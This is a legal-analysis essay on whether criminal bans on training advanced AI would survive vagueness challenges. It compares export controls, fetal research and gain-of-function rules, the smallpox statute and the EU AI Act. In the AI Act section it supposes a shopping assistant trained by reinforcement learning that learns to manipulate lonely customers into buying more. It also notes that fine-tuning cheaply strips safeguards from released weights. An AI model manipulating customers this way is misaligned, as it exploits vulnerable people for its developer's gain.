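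According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). Without a definition, the word would be a serious weakness. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 for 16-bit operations, so a data centre exceeds the threshold when it provides roughly 760 of these chips. The operator can check this by looking up each chip's TPP and adding them together.

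The export rule limits computing capacity at any moment, whereas 10^26 operations is a total over a training run. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule would therefore require a licence for a data centre far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But a customer could use slightly fewer chips indefinitely without needing a licence, however many operations they performed in total.

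Even with a numerical threshold, operators have to work out what to add together. The bureau combines "linked" data centres, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so they will have to decide how much integration makes those sites a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on this and on the threshold. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 7,000,000 TPP, also has to know whether to combine their totals. The bureau's introduction refers to power supplied to "an entity", while the law firm's summary refers to "companies".

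The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to shoppers, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. But a recommender can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so a data centre may have to learn what its customers are computing to use the exemption. Many cloud companies deliberately avoid finding this out.

Setting a numerical limit also encourages companies to design products just below it. The first chip rule, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The rule gave Nvidia clear notice of the limit, and Nvidia soon complied by selling a version of its chip in China with a slower connection and nearly the same computing speed. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later by switching to TPP.

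Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A company prosecuted over services it provided before the new rule would have a better defence than Fiber Materials did, because the agency's position was formal and public, which is close to the first of Dyk's two exceptions.

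Under a 2026 executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever earlier rules said "Artificial Intelligence", so an ordinary AI chip is now an "advanced SI" item in federal regulations. This could cause confusion if Congress made it a crime to develop superintelligence. The statute would need its own definition of the term and a sentence stating that the regulatory usage does not apply.

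### What a domestic training ban would share

An exporter normally has a finished product to measure. The 4.9-inch press, the riflescopes and the phase shifters all existed before anyone needed a licence to ship them. A ban on training applies before the model exists. This difference weakens the analogy with export controls more for a ban defined by a list of forbidden capabilities than for one defined by a compute threshold.

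Exporters also tend to be experts, or at least to know that shipping military goods abroad is regulated. The largest AI developers are experts too, but a student fine-tuning a downloaded model at home has no shipment or customs declaration to alert them to regulation. *Pulungan* suggests how a court might treat someone outside the industry, though the student could use Pulungan's defence only if the statute required wilfulness.

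The Sanders and Casar bill requires only recklessness, whereas prosecutors in *Lachman*, *Pulungan*, *Roth* and *Wu* had to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking a legal rule. This is probably the most important difference between the bill and the export cases. Congress could put the same knowledge requirement in a training ban, which would make a vagueness challenge considerably harder to win but would also make it harder to convict anyone. A developer who sincerely believed that a model fell outside the definition would go free, even if the model was as dangerous as Congress feared. Export law accepts this partly because officials can also impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

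Licensing also helps with fair notice, because a company that can ask permission can resolve its doubts before it risks prison. The First Circuit counted this against Fiber Materials. The bill would provide something similar through its charters for models above 10^25 operations, once the initial pause ends. But no official could license a model covered by its permanent bans on superintelligence and the precursor traits. An advisory ruling on whether a planned model will become superintelligent would help little if the official could not predict the model's abilities either.

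The government would argue that courts should defer to a training ban on national security grounds, as they do to export controls. That argument is reasonable where the danger is foreign weapons programmes or the theft of model weights. But judges give the government unusual freedom over foreign trade, which does not include training a model in Texas for American customers. In *Cohen Grocery*, the Supreme Court struck down a food law even though it was a wartime measure.

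Even in the export cases, courts limited their deference in a way that would affect how Congress could enforce a ban. Congress has barred courts from reviewing which items the published Munitions List designates. Yet in *Wu* the court required a jury to decide whether the exported item met the published description, and in *Pulungan* the court required the government to prove that it did. A new AI department could therefore publish a list of prohibited models and expect courts to respect it, but it would find it much harder to certify, after the training was over, that a model had been superintelligent.

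## What happened when legislatures banned kinds of biological research?

Bans on biological research resemble a training ban more closely than export controls do, because a scientist planning an experiment doesn't yet know the result. The nearest precedents are state laws against fetal "experimentation". Federal courts struck down four of them as void for vagueness between 1986 and 2001.

### When does an experiment become a test?

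After *Roe v. Wade* recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, many states restricted research on fetuses and fetal tissue. Louisiana made it a crime to "experiment" on an unborn child, or on a child born as the result of an abortion, unless the experiment was therapeutic to the child. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), solely because the word "experiment" was too vague.

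The plaintiffs' medical expert testified that doctors cannot clearly separate experiments from tests, and the state offered no evidence against this. Every standard test began as an experiment and became standard gradually, as doctors watched the results and adjusted the technique. The court added that even ordinary treatment could be an experiment if the doctor recorded the outcome and used it to treat later patients better. It decided that the statute had no core of clearly forbidden conduct.

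Judge Jerre Williams agreed that the law was invalid but denied that it was vague. The expert had described some procedures as obviously standard and others as "complete experimentation", so there were clear cases at both ends. Williams thought the expert's real complaint was that the ban would hold back medicine, which is an objection to the policy. His criticism of the claim that the law had no core of clear meaning is fair, but it might not defeat a vagueness challenge today, because *Johnson* held that a few clear cases do not make a vague provision constitutional.

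Illinois forbade anyone to "sell or experiment upon" a fetus unless the experiment was therapeutic to it, with an exception for in vitro fertilisation. In *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), federal trial judge Ann Williams considered four meanings of "experiment" that a group of fertility doctors had proposed: research that does nothing for its subject, a procedure with unpredictable results, a standard procedure that a clinic is performing for the first time, and any treatment that teaches the doctor something useful for the next patient. The bill's sponsor had defended the word by citing a dictionary definition that covered two nearly opposite activities, demonstrating a "known truth" and trying something "previously untried".

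Amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around a fetus to look for genetic disorders, showed how hard it was to tell experimental procedures from routine ones. Most doctors would have called it experimental shortly before Illinois first passed its abortion law in 1975, but ten years later the sponsor assured colleagues that the ban would not affect it. Williams asked whether a procedure becomes routine the fifth time someone performs it, or the five thousandth. It was also unclear whether the exception for IVF covered research to improve it. Clinics improve IVF by trying different vessels and growth media, and some embryos fail as a result. When a colleague asked whether the bill allowed research on IVF techniques, the sponsor said only that it allowed IVF itself.

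The state argued that the law punished only intentional violations. Williams replied that an intent requirement does not help a doctor who cannot tell a test from an experiment.

Williams also wrote that a statute is vague if "the mere passage of time" can make unlawful conduct lawful. That seems too broad. Federal law treats a drug as "new" until qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. That status also changes with time, yet the government still enforces the law. Unlike the Illinois law, however, the drug statute specifies whose opinion counts. A ban on "experimental" training methods would have the same problem as the Illinois law, since AI companies often sell a technique within months of inventing it.

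Under Utah's statute, "live unborn children may not be used for experimentation", although doctors could test them for genetic defects. Any violation was a felony, whatever the person's state of mind. A trial judge tried to save the ban by reading it to cover only research meant to increase knowledge, with no benefit to the mother or the fetus. In *Jane L. v. Bangerter*, Chief Judge Seymour (1995), writing for the Tenth Circuit, rejected this reading because it rewrote the statute, and found that "benefit" was also unclear. For example, a procedure might end one pregnancy but give the mother knowledge that helped with the next. One doctor who had developed a treatment for a fatal fetal abnormality was reluctant to testify about it because the treatment might have been a crime.

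Arizona's law had the most detailed wording. It forbade anyone to "knowingly" use tissue from an induced abortion for medical experimentation or for scientific or medical "investigation". It made exceptions for some diagnoses and for "routine" pathological examinations. Violators faced a year and a half in prison. People with Parkinson's disease sued because the law stopped them from receiving experimental transplants of fetal brain tissue. One doctor who joined the suit had already been investigated for studying whether a drug crossed the placenta.

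In *Forbes v. Napolitano* (2001), Judge Schroeder held for the Ninth Circuit that the statute's extra words only added more undefined terms. For example, doctors could not tell whether they could run a paternity test on fetal tissue. The state pointed out that the doctors in the case all agreed on which procedures to avoid. Schroeder answered that they agreed only about how much risk of prosecution they would accept. AI companies that all stayed well below an unclear capability threshold could likewise argue that their agreement showed only how much risk they would accept.

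### The rulings after *Roe*

The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. That decision removes the second ground of *Lifchez*, that the Illinois ban interfered with reproductive freedom. It also removes the reasoning of a separate opinion in *Forbes*. The vagueness holdings, like the one in *Colautti*, do not depend on a right to abortion. Seymour applied a strict test because Utah's penalties were criminal. Schroeder wrote that a criminal law without enforcement standards is invalid whatever conduct it targets.

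Even so, the rulings carry somewhat less weight than they did. Williams called vagueness especially dangerous where a law touches constitutional rights, and judges elsewhere may have read these statutes less charitably because they came from legislatures trying to restrict abortion. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a ban of this kind.

A more recent case suggests that the choice of verb matters a great deal. Indiana made it a felony to intentionally acquire, receive, sell or transfer fetal tissue, and Indiana University and three of its researchers challenged the law. A trial judge found most of those verbs vague and wondered, for example, whether passing a pipette across a laboratory bench was a "transfer". Judge Easterbrook (2019), in *Trustees of Indiana University v. Terry Curry*, reversed that ruling for the Seventh Circuit. He reasoned that people use words like "acquire" in everyday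 life, that courts exist to settle questions at the margins, and that a researcher in doubt could ask an Indiana court to declare a planned experiment lawful. He gave little weight to the prosecutors' assurances about what the law did not cover, because those could not bind their successors or prosecutors in Indiana's 90 other counties.

Judge David Hamilton dissented. The law applied most clearly to the transfer of fetal organs, but he wrote that nobody was doing that. It was unclear whether the law covered what the researchers did. A ban on superintelligence could have the same weakness, since the machines it clearly covered might be ones that nobody has built.

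Easterbrook also rejected the researchers' free-speech claim, reasoning that a rule about conduct does not become a rule about speech just because someone wants an "input into speech." The government could quote this against a developer who argued that computing, like newsprint, is an input into speech.

*Curry* supports writing a training ban with verbs for observable acts, such as starting a training run or downloading a model's weights. The Indiana law in that case applied before anyone did an experiment, so it did not matter whether the experiment was new or routine. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Forbes v. Napolitano (2000)*, Arizona passed a law in 2016 intended to make the *Forbes* ruling obsolete.

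### Five definitions of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Read literally, the phrase covers engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The US government has spent more than a decade trying to separate the dangerous research from the rest. Its current definition is in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House released in July 2026.

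| Measure | Research it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses that scientists could reasonably anticipate would make them more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people | Extra review before funding |
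| 2024 policy | Work on listed agents with any of nine outcomes, and work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Review by the institution and funder |
| 2025 order | Work on an infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes and could have significant societal consequences | Suspension or loss of federal money |
| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative societal consequences | No federal money |

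The 2014 pause applied only to named viruses, so most laboratories could see at once that it didn't affect them. It still stopped work that few people thought dangerous, including attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice for drug testing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue.

The 2017 framework replaced the list with a description of the pathogen, which led to a long argument over whether it covered an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had funded the work through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. Researchers put the spike protein of one bat coronavirus onto another, and mice infected with the combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said in 2021 that the result was unexpected and that the framework did not apply, because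 nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Critics called the work gain-of-function in the ordinary sense. In 2024 an NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that both sides could be right, depending on the definition of gain-of-function.

A 2022 Boston University experiment showed that whether research "enhances" a virus can depend on the baseline. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. In one test, the combined virus killed 80% of the infected mice, whereas Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The combined virus was therefore deadlier than Omicron but milder than the original strain. An AI law that banned "enhancing" a dangerous ability would also need to specify a baseline, because a company that combined two models might produce one that was better at hacking than the first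 but worse than the second.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 came out a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order lists seven outcomes, such as increasing an agent's transmissibility or altering its host range, that closely follow a list in a 2012 policy on research that people could misuse. The 2012 policy applied its list to only 15 agents and toxins, and it required a review. The 2025 order dropped the list of agents and cut off funding instead. If the Sanders and Casar bill took its wording from Hawley's testing programme, it was drafted in much the same way.

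### What the 2026 policy leaves unclear

Suppose a laboratory wants to learn how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug, so it grows them in small doses of the drug and keeps the survivors. The laboratory is trying to create resistance to a useful treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes. The policy therefore prohibits funding the work if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

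The policy defines those consequences as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which nearly repeats the phrase. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions and trade losses, and it adds that combined harm to areas such as health care and tourism may be enough. According to a footnote, readers should weigh the harm against the research's potential contribution to new treatments. The laboratory has to estimate the damage from a hypothetical escape and weigh it against a benefit it cannot yet measure, without knowing how probable the damage has to be. In a criminal statute, this test would look much like the clause in *Johnson*.

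If the laboratory is not aiming for resistance but might produce it anyway, whether the work is allowed depends on how likely resistance is. The policy prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while work that "could potentially" lead to one can go ahead after an independent panel reviews it. The policy defines neither phrase, though it defines "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". A 5% chance might well be non-trivial, but the policy gives no way to tell whether it is substantial.

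Scientists have complained about this, including some who want tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight of such work, thinks the policy could be either too lenient or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society's objection is mainly about breadth, and would remain even if every term were clear.

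The tuberculosis example is close to what has happened. 虎嗅网 reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that they remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which critics point out spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. These cases suggest how much more a definition can cover once it no longer names organisms. They don't prove that officials misread the definition, since it is broad enough to include a lot of tuberculosis work.

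The policy gave funding agencies until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and departments until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance suited to their own work. The 2025 suspensions continue until that guidance and the new review system are in place.

Under the policy, if a project unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The penalties are for failing to recognise or report the result, so a scientist who reports a surprising result can stay within the rules. A safe harbour for AI developers who stop training after a worrying test result could usefully include the same duty to report.

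The policy largely exempts AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor such work. A laboratory could therefore train a model to design a more contagious virus, but would lose its funding if it made the virus.

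### Losing a grant and going to prison

Courts let the government use loose terms when it chooses which research to fund. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that told a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court acknowledged that such words might be too vague in a criminal law, but thought imprecision much less serious when the government is awarding funds. The same reasoning would apply to a vagueness challenge to the gain-of-function policy.

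Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can still lose current grants and become ineligible for new federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A scientist who wrongly certifies that a project is outside the definition could face a fraud suit, although an honest mistake would not be enough for liability.

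According to the U.S. Government policy, stopping privately funded research would take new legislation. Florida enacted such a law in 2023. It prohibits any research in the state that is "reasonably likely" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who pays. Wisconsin legislators proposed a similar ban that year, but it did not pass.

Florida took most of its definition from the 2017 federal framework. The pathogen must be likely to be highly transmissible, capable of uncontrollable spread, and highly virulent. The definition excludes pathogens found in nature. It is much narrower than the 2026 policy and is unlikely to cover a tuberculosis laboratory. But under the federal framework, a panel of experts applied those words before the work began, and a wrong answer meant the scientist lost a grant. In Florida, a privately funded researcher has to apply them alone, unless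 a federal or state agency has already determined that the research creates such a pathogen. The section sets no prison term of its own and relies on the state's Department of Health to enforce it. If a legislature copied the same words into a felony statute, much more would depend on the meaning of "highly" than its original drafters intended.

### Naming the organism

Federal criminal law on pathogens mostly uses a list. The Select Agent Program lists dangerous organisms and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and anyone who has one must register with the government. Knowingly possessing one without the required registration is punishable by up to five years in prison. The 2026 policy leaves these rules in force.

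The programme also names a few restricted experiments that need approval in advance. One is deliberately giving a listed agent a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally and that could make the disease harder to control. Another is making DNA that contains the genes for a listed toxin with a lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. A scientist can look up the agent and, for the second experiment, the dose. Judging whether resistance could make a disease harder to control is less straightforward, but a scientist in doubt can ask before starting.

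A list can also fail without being vague. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge that William Christopher Gibbs had possessed the poison ricin without registering. The criminal statute referred to two numbered sections of the health regulations, but ricin was in a different section because the health department had reorganised the list in 2005. Congress corrected the reference in 2019. If an agency's regulations listed prohibited AI models, the statute would need to refer to that list in a way that still worked after renumbering.

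Listing AI models is harder than listing organisms. Anthrax bacteria exist in nature, and any competent laboratory can identify them by their DNA. A dangerous model that nobody has trained yet has no name and nothing like DNA to identify it by. A list could still cover particular training methods, or copies and modified versions of a model that already exists.

### Eighty-five percent of smallpox

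Congress made unauthorized smallpox research a crime in 2004 and tried to cover modified versions of the virus. Under 18 U.S.C. 175c, anyone who knowingly makes, possesses or transfers variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years in prison. The statute defines variola as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that contains more than 85 percent of the "gene sequence" of variola major or variola minor.

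The statute sets an exact percentage but does not explain how to measure it. The variola genome is about 186,000 letters long. One laboratory might cut it to 150,000 letters and leave those unchanged, keeping about 81% of the original. Another might keep the full length but change one letter in ten, making it 90% identical. If the percentage refers to matching letters across the whole genome, the first version would be legal and the second a crime. If it refers only to intact genes, the second might also be legal, because it might contain hardly any.

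Virologists who noticed the clause in 2005 feared that ordinary vaccine research might carry a 25-year sentence, because much of variola's DNA is nearly the same as that of its close natural relatives, including vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, recommended repealing the law, partly because scientists could not usefully define an organism by sequence similarity alone. A change to a few genes can make a virus harmless while leaving its sequence similarity far above 85 percent.

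In 2008, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dealt with the vaccinia problem by reading "derivative" to mean something made from variola, so the law does not cover natural relatives, however similar they are. That reading is sensible, and scientists usually know what a virus was made from. The opinion guides federal prosecutors but does not bind judges, and it does not settle how to count for viruses that do come from variola.

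A ban on derivatives of a named AI model could use the same test of origin, since a developer who starts from someone else's weights knows which ones they are. A percentage test would work worse for weights than for genes. Fine-tuning can change every weight very slightly, so a count of identical weights might be zero even if the model behaved almost exactly as before. A distilled model may have a different number of weights, so they couldn't be compared one by one.

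## How does European law test the same definitions?

European courts apply a test similar to the American one to criminal laws, but in the leading cases they have tolerated more vagueness, especially when the defendants were in business. The EU already has a law that bans some AI practices outright, so the test can be applied to actual wording.

### Legal certainty and its leading cases

European law requires crimes to be clearly defined. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, infers this requirement from Article 7 of the Convention. That article forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same rule, which binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice,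 which interprets EU law and can declare an EU measure invalid, draws the same inference from it. In EU law, the requirement is part of the wider principle of legal certainty.

*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned an elderly Jehovah's Witness who had called on a neighbour to discuss religion. Greek courts convicted him of proselytism, which a 1938 statute defined to include intruding on someone's beliefs by exploiting their inexperience, trust or need. The Strasbourg court found no breach of Article 7, because published Greek decisions had settled what the statute covered. It still found a violation of his right to religious freedom, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means.

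The European Court of Human Rights case that matters most to companies is *Case of Cantoni v. France* (1996), brought by a supermarket manager, Michel Cantoni. Only pharmacists could sell medicines in France, and the law defined a medicine partly as any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". Cantoni had sold vitamin C, surgical alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and similar products, and a court fined him 10,000 francs. French appeal courts disagreed about whether such products were medicines. The court in Douai ruled that vitamin C was a medicine in April 1987 and that it was not in February 1988.

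A body that then screened complaints voted 15 to nine that the definition was too vague, but the judges unanimously disagreed. They accepted that general definitions have grey areas and asked only whether this one was "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". They gave little weight to the lower courts' disagreements, because France's highest criminal court had sided with the pharmacists in every such case since at least 1957. They also expected people in business to take special care in assessing the risks of their work, and held that, with good legal advice, Cantoni should have realised that he "ran a real risk of prosecution".

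In *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice (2008) considered an EU directive that required member states to punish polluting discharges from ships if they were caused intentionally, recklessly or by "serious negligence". Shipping organisations complained that the directive did not define "serious negligence". The court replied that no legislature could list every form of negligence in advance, and that all the member states' legal systems already used the concept. It interpreted the term as a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met. It added that national laws would in any case define the exact offence.

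### How the outcomes compare

US courts would probably have decided *Intertanko* the same way, since they usually uphold words with a settled legal meaning against vagueness challenges. That reasoning would protect "reckless" in a training ban in Europe or the United States, but not "superintelligence", which no legal system has used long enough to settle its meaning.

*Cantoni* is harder to reconcile with the American decisions. In *Morales*, trial judges' disagreement about Chicago's loitering ordinance counted against it. In *Forbes*, doctors' agreement about how much risk of prosecution they would accept did not help the state. The Strasbourg judges thought it enough that a lawyer could have warned Cantoni of such a risk. A company that knows only that it might be prosecuted has some warning, but it still doesn't know what the law forbids.

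The severity of the punishment also matters less in the European test. *Hoffman Estates* requires more clarity when the penalty is criminal. In *Cantoni*, the judges said that foreseeability depends on the text, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses, but they did not mention the severity of the punishment. Cantoni faced only a modest fine, though, and I doubt the judges would have accepted as little clarity if he had faced 20 years in prison.

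Judges in European courts may not extend a criminal law by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. If a statute forbade large "training runs", a prosecutor could not argue that averaging the weights of two models was similar enough to be covered.

A European compute threshold would easily pass these tests if it came with a counting rule. A ban on models that exceed people's abilities in most domains would be much less likely to pass. In *Kokkinakis* and *Cantoni*, the European Court of Human Rights could point to decades of national decisions, but the first company charged under a new AI law would have none to consult. Even with expert legal advice, it might not be able to tell whether the law meant average adults or leading specialists.

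### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2, 2025, including some kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Most of the bans apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, not to training it. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore train a system for a banned practice, test it in its own laboratory and delete it without breaching Article 5.

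This means developers don't have to predict a system's abilities, but Article 5 does little to stop dangerous models from existing.

Some of the wording is still hard to interpret, as in the ban on manipulation. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate, but "or the effect" suggests that the result is enough.

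The Commission took the broader view in its February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, which cover a system that learned manipulation from its training even though nobody intended it. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a shopping assistant to sell more, and the assistant learns to tell lonely customers it will miss them because they then buy more. On the Commission's reading, the company may have marketed a "purposefully" manipulative system even though it never intended the manipulation. The word "purposefully" would then protect honest developers less than the intent requirement protected doctors in *Gonzales v. Carhart*.

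"Significant harm" is a matter of degree, which under the guidelines depends on how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the victims are. If the assistant persuades 200,000 customers to waste €15 each, the total loss is €3 million, but no individual has lost much. The guidelines allow for cumulative effects, so this harm could be significant, but they set no amount. They are useful to a company's lawyers, but judges do not have to follow them. An American court kept a provision with the similar phrase "materially detrimental" blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A European court might be more forgiving, partly because since 2005 EU consumer law has forbidden practices that "materially distort" people's economic behaviour.

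### The 2026 ban on nudification systems

An amendment to the AI Act added two bans that took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission proposed neither ban; the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added them during negotiations.

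The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits marketing such a system in two situations. The first is when making this material is the system's intended purpose. The second is when the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that result. A customer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

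Training is one reason a system may be illegal to sell here. The amendment's recitals, the introductory paragraphs explaining its aims, confirm that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)).

Much of the wording is precise. The recitals list the parts of the body that count as intimate and exclude cartoonish or physically impossible depictions. The text itself permits edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. A developer can check an image against these rules, much as a surgeon could check for the anatomical landmarks in *Carhart*. The result must also be "reproducible," which protects a company whose system produces a stray image that nobody can get it to make again.

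The safeguards clause is less certain. Suppose users of a general image service try to make banned pictures 100,000 times in a month, and its filters stop 99,900 of the attempts. It is debatable whether filters that let 100 pictures through "reliably prevent" them. The recitals set a lower standard, under which measures are enough if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. But a recital can only help interpret an article and cannot override it. The state of the art also changes, so filters that are adequate this year may not be next year.

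The clause is also unclear for developers who publish their models' weights. It applies only if users can get the banned material without "significant technical modification". Someone with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. That modification is small in cost, but arguably significant in the skill it takes or its effect on the model.

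The Commission is still drafting guidelines that explain these terms. Its consultation on the draft runs until January 8, 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. By then, companies will have been subject to the ban for more than a month. The delay doesn't make the ban invalid, since a law has to be clear without official guidance, but the guidelines would have been more useful before the ban took effect.

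### Systemic risk as a moving comparison

The act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Maldonado prefers this kind of definition to a fixed figure because it adjusts as the technology changes.

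The definition has serious gaps as a guide to conduct. It does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a new model has to match them at everything. Suppose a distilled model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, beats the three leading models at chemistry, comes close to them in programming and is far behind at everything else. A lawyer could argue either way about whether it matches their capabilities.

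A model that is behind its rivals at release normally falls further behind as they improve, so it is unlikely to enter the class later unless its developer improves it. The moving frontier is a bigger problem for a developer still planning a model. If training and testing will take a year, the developer must guess how good its rivals will be by then. "Recorded" probably excludes abilities that a rival has kept secret, but the act does not specify who has to record them.

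The presumption at 10^25 FLOP removes much of this uncertainty. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model exceeds that figure, it can submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the model stays in the class. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide for itself whether its model is among the most advanced.

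*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a model can be classified without exceeding the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although exceeding it is sufficient. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It also publishes a list of models in the class, and a developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months.

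Designation gives a company very good notice of what it has to do next, because the decision names the model. The buyer in *Pulungan*, by contrast, went to prison over an official ruling he had no way to see. But the Commission can designate only a model it knows about, usually one that already exists. A criminal law could therefore use designation to forbid further training or distribution of a named model, but could not fairly use it to punish the original training.

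Rebutting a presumption that a model is dangerous would also work differently in a criminal trial. A regulator can reasonably ask a company to prove that its model is harmless. Prosecutors normally have to prove every element of a crime, so a criminal statute that left the engineer to disprove the danger would raise a separate objection under the presumption of innocence. The European Court of Human Rights allows some presumptions against defendants, within reasonable limits.

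### Fines and enforcement in late 2026

Breaching an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Developers that breach the rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €2.8 billion for a banned practice or €1.2 billion for breaching the model rules. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000 for a banned practice.

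These are administrative fines, but the Strasbourg court considers a penalty's severity and purpose, whatever the law calls it. In 2011 it treated a €6 million competition fine on an Italian drug company as criminal for fair-trial rights. The amendment's recitals accept that penalties under the new bans may be "of a criminal nature". A company fined billions would have a strong argument that the definition behind its fine has to satisfy Article 49. The argument would resemble Justice Gorsuch's view that harsh civil penalties call for clear laws.

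The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for AI models on August 2, 2026. Just before then, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which gives companies a chance to resolve doubts before anyone proposes a fine. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

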